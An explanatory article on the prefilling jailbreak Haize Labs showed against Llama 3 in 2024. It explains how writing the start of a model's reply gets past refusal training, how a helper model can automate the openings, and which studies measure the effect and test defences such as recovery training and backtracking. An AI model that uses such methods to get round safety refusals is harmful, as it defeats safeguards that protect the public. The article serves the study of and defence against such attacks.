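# Haize Labs' April 2024 jailbreak of Llama 3 by starting the model's reply for it

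## What Haize Labs showed about Llama 3

In April 2024 the start-up Haize Labs published a simple jailbreak of Llama 3, a language model that Meta had just released. A jailbreak is any method by which a user gets a model to produce material that its safety training taught it to refuse. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machine. Haize Labs wrote the first words of a harmful reply and let the model continue. The model often did, although it refused the same request when it wrote the whole reply itself. Researchers call this technique prefilling, or priming.

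### How someone else can start a model's reply

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, according to Meta (2024) in its launch post, *Introducing Meta Llama 3*. The software running the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. If x stands for everything that comes before the reply, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, then what the model computes at step t is

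$$P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The earlier tokens of the reply are to the right of the bar, along with the user's question. The model processes these tokens like any other input and has no separate record of where they came from.

A chat template turns a conversation into a single string of tokens that a model can process. It marks the start and end of the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The prepared text normally ends there, and the model writes the reply, as it learned to do in training.

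Mathematically, the input text does not have to end at the marker that opens the model's turn. Suppose someone wants a bare numbered list of what to pack for a week of hiking, with no introductory paragraph. They can put "1." just after the marker. Because the next token now has to follow "1.", the model will almost certainly name a piece of equipment, and then very likely start a new line with "2.". The model's input after the "1." is exactly the same as it would be if the model had produced the "1." itself.

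Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Anthropic built support for prefilling into the interface of its Claude models for "better steerability". They also warned that attackers could use it.

A visitor to an ordinary chat website can't start the model's reply. The operator's software assembles the template and puts whatever the visitor types inside the user's turn, so a "1." typed into the box is just part of the question. With an open-weight model, the person asking the question is often also the operator. That person controls the whole text, including the markers, and can write as much of the reply as they like before the model starts. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes such models as supporting prefilling natively.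 Hardware is not a major obstacle either. Hugging Face, a site where many developers download models, describes the smaller Llama 3 in its launch note *Welcome Llama 3* as a model for consumer-size graphics processors.

### What Meta had done to make the model safe

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, and as a version that Meta had trained further for use as a chatbot. This section is about the chatbot version's refusals.

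Meta (2024) described its safety work in a second post on the same day, *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*. The company ran automated and manual evaluations in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. Experts from inside and outside the company red-teamed the model, attacking it on purpose to find out how it might misbehave. To fix weaknesses in early versions, Meta fine-tuned the model on examples of safe and helpful responses to risky prompts. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which responses are better and safer and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Meta then tested the model again and worked on the remaining problems. The part of this work that uses examples and ratings to teach a model to decline harmful requests can be called refusal training.

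Meta was also trying to make Llama 3 refuse less often. Developers had complained that Llama 2, the previous generation, refused to answer innocent questions. Meta gave the example of a user who asks how to kill a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" will refuse. Meta said it had used high-quality data to teach Llama 3 to distinguish such questions from harmful ones, and that it was much less likely to refuse by mistake.

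As Meta describes it, all of this work starts from what the user asks. In the fine-tuning examples, the prompt contains the risky material and the response is safe. In the launch post, Meta says its red teams used human experts and automated methods to generate adversarial prompts, which are user messages designed to draw out a bad response. Meta doesn't mention in either post any test in which someone other than the model wrote the start of the reply.

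Meta described a "system-level" approach to safety, in which the model is one component and the developer adds others around it. It released Llama Guard 2, a separate model that checks prompts and responses for unsafe content, and advised developers to filter all of Llama 3's inputs and outputs. Meta filtered both prompts and responses in its own assistant, Meta AI. A filter on responses could in principle catch a harmful reply however it began. But these filters are separate programs, and someone running Llama 3 at home can leave them out. The only safeguard left is then the refusal behavior trained into the model's parameters, which is what Haize Labs attacked.

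### The demonstration

Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang co-founded and led, sold tools for stress-testing and monitoring AI systems and did red teaming for leading AI developers. Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company that buys software firms, announced on 17 September 2026 that it had acquired Haize Labs.

The main independent account of the demonstration is The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*, a news article that reproduces some of Haize Labs' own images. Haize Labs first gave Llama 3 a harmful request in the ordinary way, and the model refused. The company then made the same kind of request but inserted a short piece of harmful text between the prompt and the start of the model's answer. The model would often continue on the same subject. Haize Labs did not alter the model's parameters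 or need a cleverly worded question.

This comparison is the most informative part of the demonstration. Meta's refusal training worked on the plain request, but a few words at the start of the model's reply were often enough to stop that training from having any effect. If Llama 3 had answered harmful requests either way, the natural conclusion would have been that the training was poor.

Some invented numbers help to show how a model can do well in ordinary tests and badly in this one. Say that a model begins a compliant reply to a harmful request once in a thousand tries, and that after such a beginning it goes on to a harmful answer half the time. A tester who only sends requests will see a harmful answer by this route about once in two thousand tries. A tester who supplies the beginning will see one every second try. The model is identical in both tests; the second tester has just removed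 the step at which it nearly always turned away. (The figures would not carry over exactly in practice, since a supplied opening may be unlike anything the model would have written.)

Haize Labs also found that nobody had to write the openings by hand. A second language model, trained to be helpful and less inclined to refuse, could draft the start of a harmful response, and a program could then pass that text to Llama 3 as the start of its own reply. This meant the attack could be automated for a long list of requests. It also took little skill, because the person running it did not have to find wording that worked on a particular model, as many jailbreaks require.

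A helper model that is willing to begin a harmful answer is presumably willing to finish it, so the attacker can get harmful text of some sort without Llama 3. The attacker gains only what Llama 3 does better than the helper. That could be a lot if Llama 3 is much more capable, and very little if it isn't, but The Decoder reports no comparison. The automated version of the attack is therefore good evidence that Llama 3's refusals failed, but rather weak evidence about how much anyone's ability to do harm increased.

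The length of the opening also mattered. Llama 3 might still refuse after a very short one. The Decoder reproduces a chart from Haize Labs in which longer openings have a higher attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack yields a reply judged harmful. The article also reports that when the opening was too long, the model responded only with a warning about the amount of text and then a rejection. Success may rise with length up to some point and then collapse, but The Decoder does not say where that point lies.

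The Decoder gives no percentages in its text, only the word "often", and it does not say which of the two sizes of Llama 3 Haize Labs used. Its account establishes that the weakness existed and was easy to exploit, but is too imprecise for ranking Llama 3 against other models or telling how the risk varied with the kind of request.

### Reception

Haize Labs' explanation was that Llama 3 is "so good at being helpful" that its learned protections fail when someone starts its reply for it. It also drew the much broader conclusion that language models cannot reflect on what they are saying while they say it.

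The Decoder repeated both claims. It also noted Meta's extensive safety work and the model's good results on standard safety benchmarks, and wrote that the jailbreak showed that this "may not mean much". That goes somewhat further than the evidence. A benchmark that sends harmful requests and counts refusals measures how the model behaves when it writes the whole reply itself. The demonstration gave no reason to doubt those counts, since Llama 3 refused under that condition too. But a good score doesn't guarantee the same behavior when someone else controls how the model runs. The difference may be small for a model on a company's servers, behind a fixed template. It is a serious limitation for a model that Meta was offering as a download, because the people most likely to want harmful output can choose the conditions under which it runs. The Decoder observed that simple methods often get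 around the safeguards of closed models as well, but that open models give an attacker more to work with. Supporters and critics of open release draw opposite lessons from this.

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Given its position at the release, it might have said that the model was never meant to be used alone and that developers should put filters around it. That would be a fair answer for businesses building products on Llama 3, but it would not address users who don't want to filter anything.

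Comment by named researchers on the demonstration itself is just as hard to find. The closest is *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz from the days after the release, which discusses Meta's general approach. Mowshowitz read Meta's documents as treating safety as a property of each deployment, chosen by the deployer, rather than of the model itself. He noted that someone had already reported a jailbreak, although he did not count the report as proof of a full one. He did not hold it against Meta, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent jailbreaks either. He was more critical about the case where people download the model and ignore the safeguards around it, writing, "I assume there is no plan."

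Mowshowitz was thinking mostly of fine-tuning, and he expected that people would soon retrain Llama 3 to remove its safety precautions entirely. Anyone who had downloaded the model already had this other way past its refusals. Prefilling took less work, because it needed no training data or training run, and it worked on the model as Meta had released it. It was also more useful to researchers, because a prefilled reply comes from the original parameters. Retraining changes those parameters, so researchers can learn rather little from a retrained model's harmful answers about how the original's refusals worked.

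Academic interest in the technique grew in 2024. In June, Qi and colleagues called prefilling attacks an "emerging paradigm", and in December the jailbreak paper *AdvPrefix* cited the Haize Labs demonstration.

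## Who can start a model's reply, and what counts as success

Prefilling differs from other jailbreaks mainly in the access it needs. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) stated in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that the attacker must be able to get the model's next-token prediction for any input. For a chat model, this means being able to put text after the marker that opens the model's turn.

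### Other ways past a refusal

The most familiar jailbreaks are persuasive prompts. For example, the user might invent a role-play or claim a professional reason for asking. These prompts go entirely in the user's turn, so a user can try them on any chat website, and the model still writes its reply from the first token.

A second family of jailbreaks adds an optimised string to the user's message. A program repeatedly changes the string until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Vega and colleagues compared their work with a method of this kind that Zou and colleagues published earlier in 2023. The search uses a model's parameters, but people can then try the finished string on a closed model because it is part of the user's message.

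Optimised strings and prefilling aim at the same point in the reply. Let x be the text before the reply and y₁ to yₖ the first k tokens of an agreeable answer. The search program looks for an x that makes

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x)$$

large. Someone who prefills leaves x alone and simply writes y₁ to yₖ. This saves a lot of work: Vega and colleagues put the cost of the search at one to two hours of computing per request, while a language model could draft an opening for them in about a second.

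Retraining changes the model itself. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, a paper from October 2023, used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters, to remove refusals from all three sizes of Llama 2's chat version. The largest then refused less than 1% of harmful prompts on two benchmarks, with no apparent loss of general performance. Other methods edit the parameters directly. Either way, the altered model will then comply with anyone who prompts it normally, whereas a prefilled opening has to be supplied again for each reply.

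### A test from December 2023

Vega and colleagues published their paper four months before Haize Labs' demonstration. People running Llama 2 on their own machines had also noticed the weakness, and at least one of them had published a description of it, with suggestions for better training, before Llama 3 came out. Haize Labs therefore showed that Meta's new model still had a known weakness.

The 2023 test targeted the chat versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open-weight model, each in two sizes. The researchers took harmful requests from a public collection called Harmful Behaviors, using 35 to develop the attack and the other 485 to test it. They had a base model draft the openings, much as Haize Labs later used a helper model. They would have preferred to study openings written by people but did not have time.

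A second program, Llama Guard, judged whether each reply was harmful. (It is the predecessor of the Llama Guard 2 that Meta released with Llama 3.) For the smaller Llama 2, one of the researchers also judged the replies by hand. These are the attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Target and judge | No attack | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard | 0% | 66% |
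| Llama 2 7B, human judge | under 1% | 91% |
| Llama 2 13B, Llama Guard | 0% | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6% | 86% |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama Guard | 1% | 86% |

Llama 2 shows the same pattern that Haize Labs later found in Llama 3. It almost always refused harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply, but failed to refuse most of the time when someone else wrote the beginning. Both judges' figures show an effect far too large to be an accident of the test.

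### Two judges, two success rates

An attack success rate depends on the judge as well as the model. For the same attack on Llama 2 7B, changing the judge raised the rate from 66% to 91%.

Vega and colleagues reported how the two sets of verdicts overlapped. Out of every hundred prefilled replies, roughly:

| | Llama Guard: harmful | Llama Guard: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 60 | 31 |
| Human: safe | 6 | 3 |

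They took the human verdicts as correct and concluded that Llama Guard too often failed to flag harmful replies. They suspected that it put too much weight on apologies and refusal phrases. In one of their examples, the model gave a long harmful answer with warnings mixed in, and Llama Guard classified it as safe.

Llama Guard flagged about 66% of the prefilled replies that the human judge called harmful and about 68% of those the judge called safe, so the table shows no sign that it could tell the two kinds apart. The second percentage is based on only about forty replies and could be well off.

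The automatic check could still tell a plain refusal from a typical prefilled reply, since it flagged none of Llama 2's replies when there was no attack. The automatic figures are therefore good evidence that prefilling changed the model's behavior, but much weaker evidence for finer comparisons. The paper treats the drop from 66% to 51% between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models as a sign that the larger one was safer. That may be right, but nobody judged the larger model's replies by hand, and a model that apologizes more while giving the same content could produce the same drop.

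The misses also matter because Meta advised developers to put a filter around the model. By the human judge's standard, this filter let through about a third of the harmful replies. Llama Guard 2 may have done better, but a developer could not assume that a filter would catch every harmful reply the model produced.

The human verdicts have a weakness too, because only one of the paper's authors made them. The researchers published the labels so that others could check them. A second reader would probably agree with most of the labels but might well disagree about the mixed replies.

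### Replies that are hard to classify

A prefilled reply can start with harmful material and end with a refusal. Vega and colleagues counted such replies as harmful, reasoning that a realistic attacker wants the material and won't mind what comes after it. This seems right, since the attacker can still use the material despite the refusal.

They made an exception when the model switched to a refusal early in its reply. In one case the model began to answer a question about poison and almost immediately said it could not help. They labelled this reply safe because it contained no substantial amount of useful harmful content. The paper doesn't define the cutoff between this reply and the one with a refusal in its last sentence. Where the cutoff falls matters for any model that learns to stop partway, because a strict judge may count many of its recoveries as failures.

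In other replies, the model complies throughout but gives nothing useful. The researchers found it relatively easy to get a harmful reply and much harder to get a good one. Some successful attacks produced only very general information, and some may have produced false information. They still counted as successes because the researchers measured whether the model complied and left the quality of its answers to later work. This is slightly inconsistent with the poison case, where the model stopped complying partway and the label depended on whether the reply was useful. Usefulness apparently didn't affect the label when the model complied to the end.

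Whether an error makes a reply less dangerous depends on the request. Wrong instructions for breaking into a computer network will probably fail, but wrong instructions for handling dangerous chemicals could injure the person following them and perhaps people nearby. Accuracy hardly matters in a post encouraging drunk driving, because the harm comes from people reading and believing it.

So the 91% is a good measure of whether Llama 2's refusals held when someone else started the reply, but it is weak evidence of how much a malicious user would gain. The doubt about Haize Labs' helper model is stronger here because the helper for the smaller Llama 2 was the base model of the same size, so the gain over using the helper alone may have been close to nothing.

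In another respect a success rate can understate the danger. It normally describes one reply per request, but someone running a model at home can generate as many replies as they like and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests nearly every time, so this figure is only a rough guide. But a defense that cuts the success rate per attempt from 90% to 20% may still do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

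The figures apply only to the requests tested. Vega and colleagues took all of these from the Harmful Behaviors collection and named privacy as an area that needed more targeted requests.

### Prefilling in hosted models

Vega and colleagues argued that a service is protected from prefilling if it doesn't let users start the reply, whether the model is open or closed. A company could offer Llama 2 this way. The researchers thought that OpenAI's ChatGPT and its programming interface very likely worked this way, and left those models out of the study.

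The protection only blocks prefilling, so persuasive prompts and optimised strings still reach the model. It also depends on the operator's choices, and for several years Anthropic let developers start Claude's replies. In a guide to its programming interface, Anthropic explained the technique under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". A later page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character consistent in role-play and getting answers in a fixed format such as JSON, which many programs use for data.

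Developers also used prefilling to get around refusals they considered unnecessary, as Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* acknowledges. The jailbreak uses the same technique. A developer whose harmless question about medication keeps being refused and an attacker with a harmful question both write the start of a compliant answer, so the interface can distinguish them only by what they ask for.

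Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for that day state that the model does not support prefilling, but give no reason. According to Anthropic's prompting guide, the change applies to Claude 4.6 models onward, and a request with a prefilled reply now returns an error. Earlier models keep the feature. The guide explains that newer models are intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It also says that a clear request should now be enough for developers who used prefilling to avoid needless refusals. Anthropic does not present the change as a safety measure.

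Anthropic may also have had a technical reason. It had never allowed prefilling in extended thinking, where Claude reasons at length before it replies, and it recommended a newer form of thinking for Opus 4.6. A model that is supposed to think first is hard to combine with a reply that someone else has already begun. This is a guess, though, and safety may also have played a part that Anthropic did not mention. Anthropic does sometimes state a protective purpose. When it later stopped some developers from editing the conversation around Claude's reasoning, it said in *Preserved thinking* that it wanted to prevent others from copying the model's abilities without permission.

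The change affected how Anthropic assessed misuse. For its safety report on Opus 4.6, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic had another AI model probe Opus 4.6 for bad behavior. This auditor could still prefill replies, because that helped a little in drawing out information about the model. But Anthropic told the model that scored the results not to treat behavior after such a prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since the public could no longer prefill replies. Excluding that behavior is reasonable when estimating what customers can do, but it would not be for a model that people can download and prefill themselves.

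Anthropic still lets developers write complete replies in Claude's name earlier in a conversation. For instance, a developer could invent three previous answers in rhyme and then ask a fourth question. Claude would probably be inclined to rhyme again, but it would write its new reply from the first token. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefill and describes partial prefill, in which the model has to finish a reply that someone else began, as more powerful. It still tests for full-turn prefill, and found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5, but later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6.

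Anthropic could withdraw partial prefilling from its new models by changing what its servers accept. Meta could not do this for copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded, and in 2026 Struppek and colleagues still described the weakness to prefilling as systematic in open-weight models. Such a model can resist prefilling on someone else's machine only if the resistance is in its parameters before release.

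## Why refusal can stop at the first words

In June 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training changes a model's behavior mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment, and it would explain why prefilling got past Llama 3's refusals. Their paper later won one of three outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

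### Splitting the probability of a harmful reply

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is a product. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply whose first token is h₁. Then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the chance that the reply starts this way, and the second is the chance that it then continues as h does. Refusal training is meant to make the product small, which takes only one small factor. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training pushes the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The harmful reply then never appears in ordinary use, but anyone who supplies h₁ gets it every time.

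Here is a less extreme case with invented numbers. (Any single long reply has a minute probability, so the figures lump all harmful replies together.) Two developers start from the same base model and train it to refuse:

| | Starts to comply | Harmful answer after such a start | Harmful answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Shallow training | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
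| Deeper training | 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |

Ordinary requests get about one harmful answer in 11,000 tries from either trained model. Prefilling gets a harmful answer in nine tries out of ten from the first model, but in fewer than one in a hundred from the second, deeper version. A developer who looks only at the results for ordinary requests can't tell the two apart, and has no reason to do the extra work that the deeper version needs.

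### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in the roughly 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Training could therefore have produced nearly all of these refusals by making a handful of tokens more likely. The percentages alone are weak evidence that it did, because a model could use a stock phrase and still have deeper resistance.

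The next experiment measured how much a refusal opening achieves without any refusal training. Qi and colleagues took the two base models and prefilled their replies with the start of a refusal, which is the jailbreak in reverse. These are the shares of replies that GPT-4 then judged harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
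| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without having their replies started for them. So a few words of apology at the start of the reply made a base model about as safe as Meta's or Google's training had. In the text that base models learn from, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. The base model can already continue a refusal, so training only has to get it to begin one.

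That establishes that a shortcut exists. To find out whether Meta's and Google's training had taken it, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, using KL divergence. This is a measure of how far one set of predictions departs from another. Both models read the same text and give every possible next token v a probability. For each token, one takes the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the base model's, and then averages these values, weighted by the trained model's probabilities:

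$$D_{KL} = \sum_v P_{\text{trained}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The result is zero if the two models' predictions are identical. It grows as the trained model gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

The researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to the 330 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base and chat models the request and the answer up to that point. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, for both Llama and Gemma. Later in a harmful answer, the chat model predicted roughly what the base model did.

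KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it made the model safer, as Qi and colleagues warn. Some of the decline would probably also happen without any failure of safety training. Qi and colleagues cite work by Lin and others, outside any safety context, in which trained and base models grew more alike as a text went on. With more preceding text, two competent models have less room to differ in their predictions of what comes next.

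The models' behavior is firmer evidence. Llama 2's chat version gave harmful answers 0% of the time without a prefilled reply, 42% when its reply was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% with the first forty. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, as one would expect if the protection was in those tokens.

Some protection did survive, though. Qi later told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that if the initial response is bad, "the whole answer will be bad". That is too strong for these data, since 43% of the replies fell short of GPT-4's top score even after forty harmful tokens. (Some of those may have been milder harmful answers rather than refusals.)

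Shallow alignment would also help to explain why other attacks work. If a model picks tokens more randomly than usual, a reply will sometimes not open with a refusal, and little then prevents the rest from being harmful. The effects of fine-tuning are also consistent with this explanation. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most in the first few tokens, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the parameters.

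### Why training would stop there

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the two usual stages of refusal training. In the first, the model imitates replies that people wrote. A person writing a safe reply to a dangerous request refuses straight away. Nobody would naturally write three steps of the instructions and then apologize, so the model has no examples of refusing partway through a reply.

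The second stage of training scores replies that the model itself has written. By then the model has learned to open with a refusal, so its replies almost never begin harmfully. The shallow model in the invented example would start to comply about ten times in 100,000 replies. There is therefore almost no harmful text to penalize later in the replies, and the model has few cases from which it could learn to stop complying once it has started.

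Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a model learns mostly from the first words of even an ordinary refusal. In training, the push on the score of the correct next token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model gives "cannot" a probability of 2% at the start of a reply and gives a later word of the refusal 98%. The push is then 0.98 for "cannot" and 0.02 for the later word, about fifty times less.

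Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this on the assumption that the base model is almost certain of every later token. But when they measured the base models of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around one half. At that level the push is still half of its maximum, so the effect can explain why the model learns less from later tokens, but hardly why it would learn almost nothing from them. The lack of any example in which a reply starts harmfully and then refuses is probably the more important cause.

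In the same measurements, the probabilities rose in harmful answers as well as refusals. A base model tends to continue whatever kind of reply has been started. Refusal training benefits from this tendency when the model writes its own opening, but an attacker can exploit it by writing the opening for the model.

Qi and colleagues did not test Llama 3. They chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they thought these models' safety training came closest to that of the leading closed models. Applying their explanation to Llama 3 is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Meta described the same two kinds of training for Llama 3 and Haize Labs found the behavior that shallow alignment predicts. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later compared the trained and base versions of a close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, on HEx-PHI requests. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete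 Learning* reports a KL divergence between the two of about 1.8 at the start of the reply, falling to about 0.5 later.

### Haize Labs' argument about self-reflection

Haize Labs blamed a lack of self-reflection instead, which, as The Decoder reports, it saw as a fundamental problem for AI safety. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Llama 3 continues harmful text that it would have refused to begin.
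2. A system able to examine its own words as it wrote them would stop.
3. Therefore Llama 3 lacks this ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The demonstration supports premise 1, at least as a claim about what often happens, but premise 2 is much weaker. To stop, a model has to register that its reply is harmful and be disposed to break off when it does. Training has to supply that disposition, and on Qi and colleagues' account it never did. A model could register the harm and still continue, because in nearly everything it learned from, a reply that starts giving instructions goes on to finish them.

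These two views lead to different predictions. If the model lacks the ability, nothing inside it should distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones as it writes, and asking it about its own reply should not help. Teaching it to stop should also be hard, because the training would have to build the ability from scratch. If the model lacks only the training, it should already have the information and use it when prompted, and fairly few examples should be enough to teach it to stop.

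In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 whether replies it had written earlier were harmful. It flagged 98% of the harmful ones and 9% of the harmless ones. The sample had only 50 of each kind, and the researchers had picked explicitly harmful replies, so the cases were easy. The model could evidently recognize harm in its own words, but it was judging finished text in a separate prompt, so the test doesn't show whether it also does so while writing.

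Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Partway through a harmful reply, they inserted a second copy of the marker that opens the model's turn. Several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, then often refused, with no change to their parameters. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity at this marker also distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was substantially less accurate at the last token of the reply itself.

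That last result gives Haize Labs some support, because a model that assesses its reply only when interrupted is not examining its words as it writes them. But Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that even without interruption, a pattern of internal activity typical of harmful content was active while Llama 3.1 8B wrote such content. They averaged the activity over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The pattern appeared even for one attack whose disguised requests had not activated it. For two of the three attacks they studied, a pattern typical of refusal was also strongly active, but the model kept writing.

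This is what one would expect if the model had the ability but lacked the training. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all three attacks worked through the user's message rather than through prefilling. A pattern that separates harmful text from harmless text may also reflect the text's subject rather than anything like a judgment about it.

A model might also stop because it notices that someone else wrote its opening. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama 3.1 70B harmless openings on topics such as food and sport, and found that it could often report the insertion when asked. It did this by comparing the reply with what it would have written, and only when it was about to answer the question. But noticing is not enough to make a model change course. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation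 on harmless questions of preference between how well models detected inserted text and how often they departed from it.

Whether a model can return to refusing after its reply has been started for it seems to depend on training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Claude models as trained to resist prefilling and reasonably good at turning away from out-of-character words. Llama 2 also learned to return to refusing when Qi and colleagues trained it on a few hundred suitable examples, which suggests it already had at least some of the necessary ability.

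A model that stops partway through a harmful reply may have learned only that an apology follows harmful text, much as it learned that "2." follows "1." in a list. Whether a model stops or continues is therefore a poor test of self-reflection.

Whether Llama 3 lacked self-reflection depends on what Haize Labs meant by the term. If it means reliably checking one's reply and acting on the result, Llama 3 did lack it, but then the conclusion adds little to premise 1. If it means any ability to assess one's own words, the evidence from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 counts against the claim. The remedy also depends on the meaning, since a missing ability might require a different kind of model, while missing training requires different training examples.

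## Teaching models to recover from a harmful start

If refusal training never shows a model how to stop partway through a harmful reply, the obvious remedy is to train it on examples of doing so. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024 on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. A small amount of extra training cut the success rate of prefilling to below 5%.

### Examples that change direction

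Each training example is built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The researchers kept only the first k tokens of h and put r directly after them. The resulting text looks like a mistake because a set of instructions breaks off and an apology follows.

Qi and colleagues built 256 of these examples. Half the time they set k to zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they used a random whole number from 1 to 100. If every answer had broken off after ten tokens, the model might have learned to refuse only at the eleventh.

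A model that trains on nothing but refusals may start refusing everything. The researchers therefore mixed in ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, with answers that the original Llama 2 chat model had written. This pushed the model to go on treating harmless requests as it always had. The training minimized the average of

$$0.2 \times \big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8 \times \big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

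where x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it. Each term shrinks as the model gives the desired text a higher probability. The harmful tokens are only to the right of the bar, so the training never rewards the model for writing them.

These are the attack success rates before and after:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original Llama 2 chat | After recovery training |
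|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training made the model slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other attacks also became less effective. On the HEx-PHI requests, the success rate fell from 37% to 18% for optimised strings and from 55% to 11% for attacks that vary how the model picks its tokens. This supports the view that these attacks had all relied on shallow safety alignment.

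The test was fairly easy, though. None of the supplied openings was longer than the longest in training, and all of them began straightforward harmful answers, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the method handles openings in a different style.

Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's refusals, although in several cases it did less damage than it did to the original model. Qi and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning method that limits how much the model's predictions for the first five tokens can change. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose such a limit, but people who fine-tune a downloaded model themselves can leave it out.

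### Taking back part of a reply

A model that recovers in this way still leaves the harmful opening visible to the reader. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, by Zhang, Chi and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (2024), describes a way to remove it, which they tested on Llama 3. The model can produce a special reset token, and the software then deletes everything before that token and shows only the new reply.

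The researchers used the base version of the 8-billion-parameter model because Meta's safety training would have confused the comparison. They trained one copy to backtrack and another on the same data without backtracking. Prefilling succeeded 85.0% of the time against the copy without backtracking and 2.6% against the backtracking copy, which reset in 98.9% of its replies. The 85.0% figure is not for Meta's chat version. For a small Gemma model, the rate fell less, from 50.4% to 11.6%.

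After training to imitate examples, the Llama copy still reset in only 0.2% of its replies to ordinary harmful requests. The researchers then trained it on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. The better reply included a reset when the opening was harmful, and the worse reply included one when the opening was safe. This training raised the reset rate to 49.9%. Qi and colleagues had succeeded with imitation alone, perhaps because their model already had extensive refusal training.

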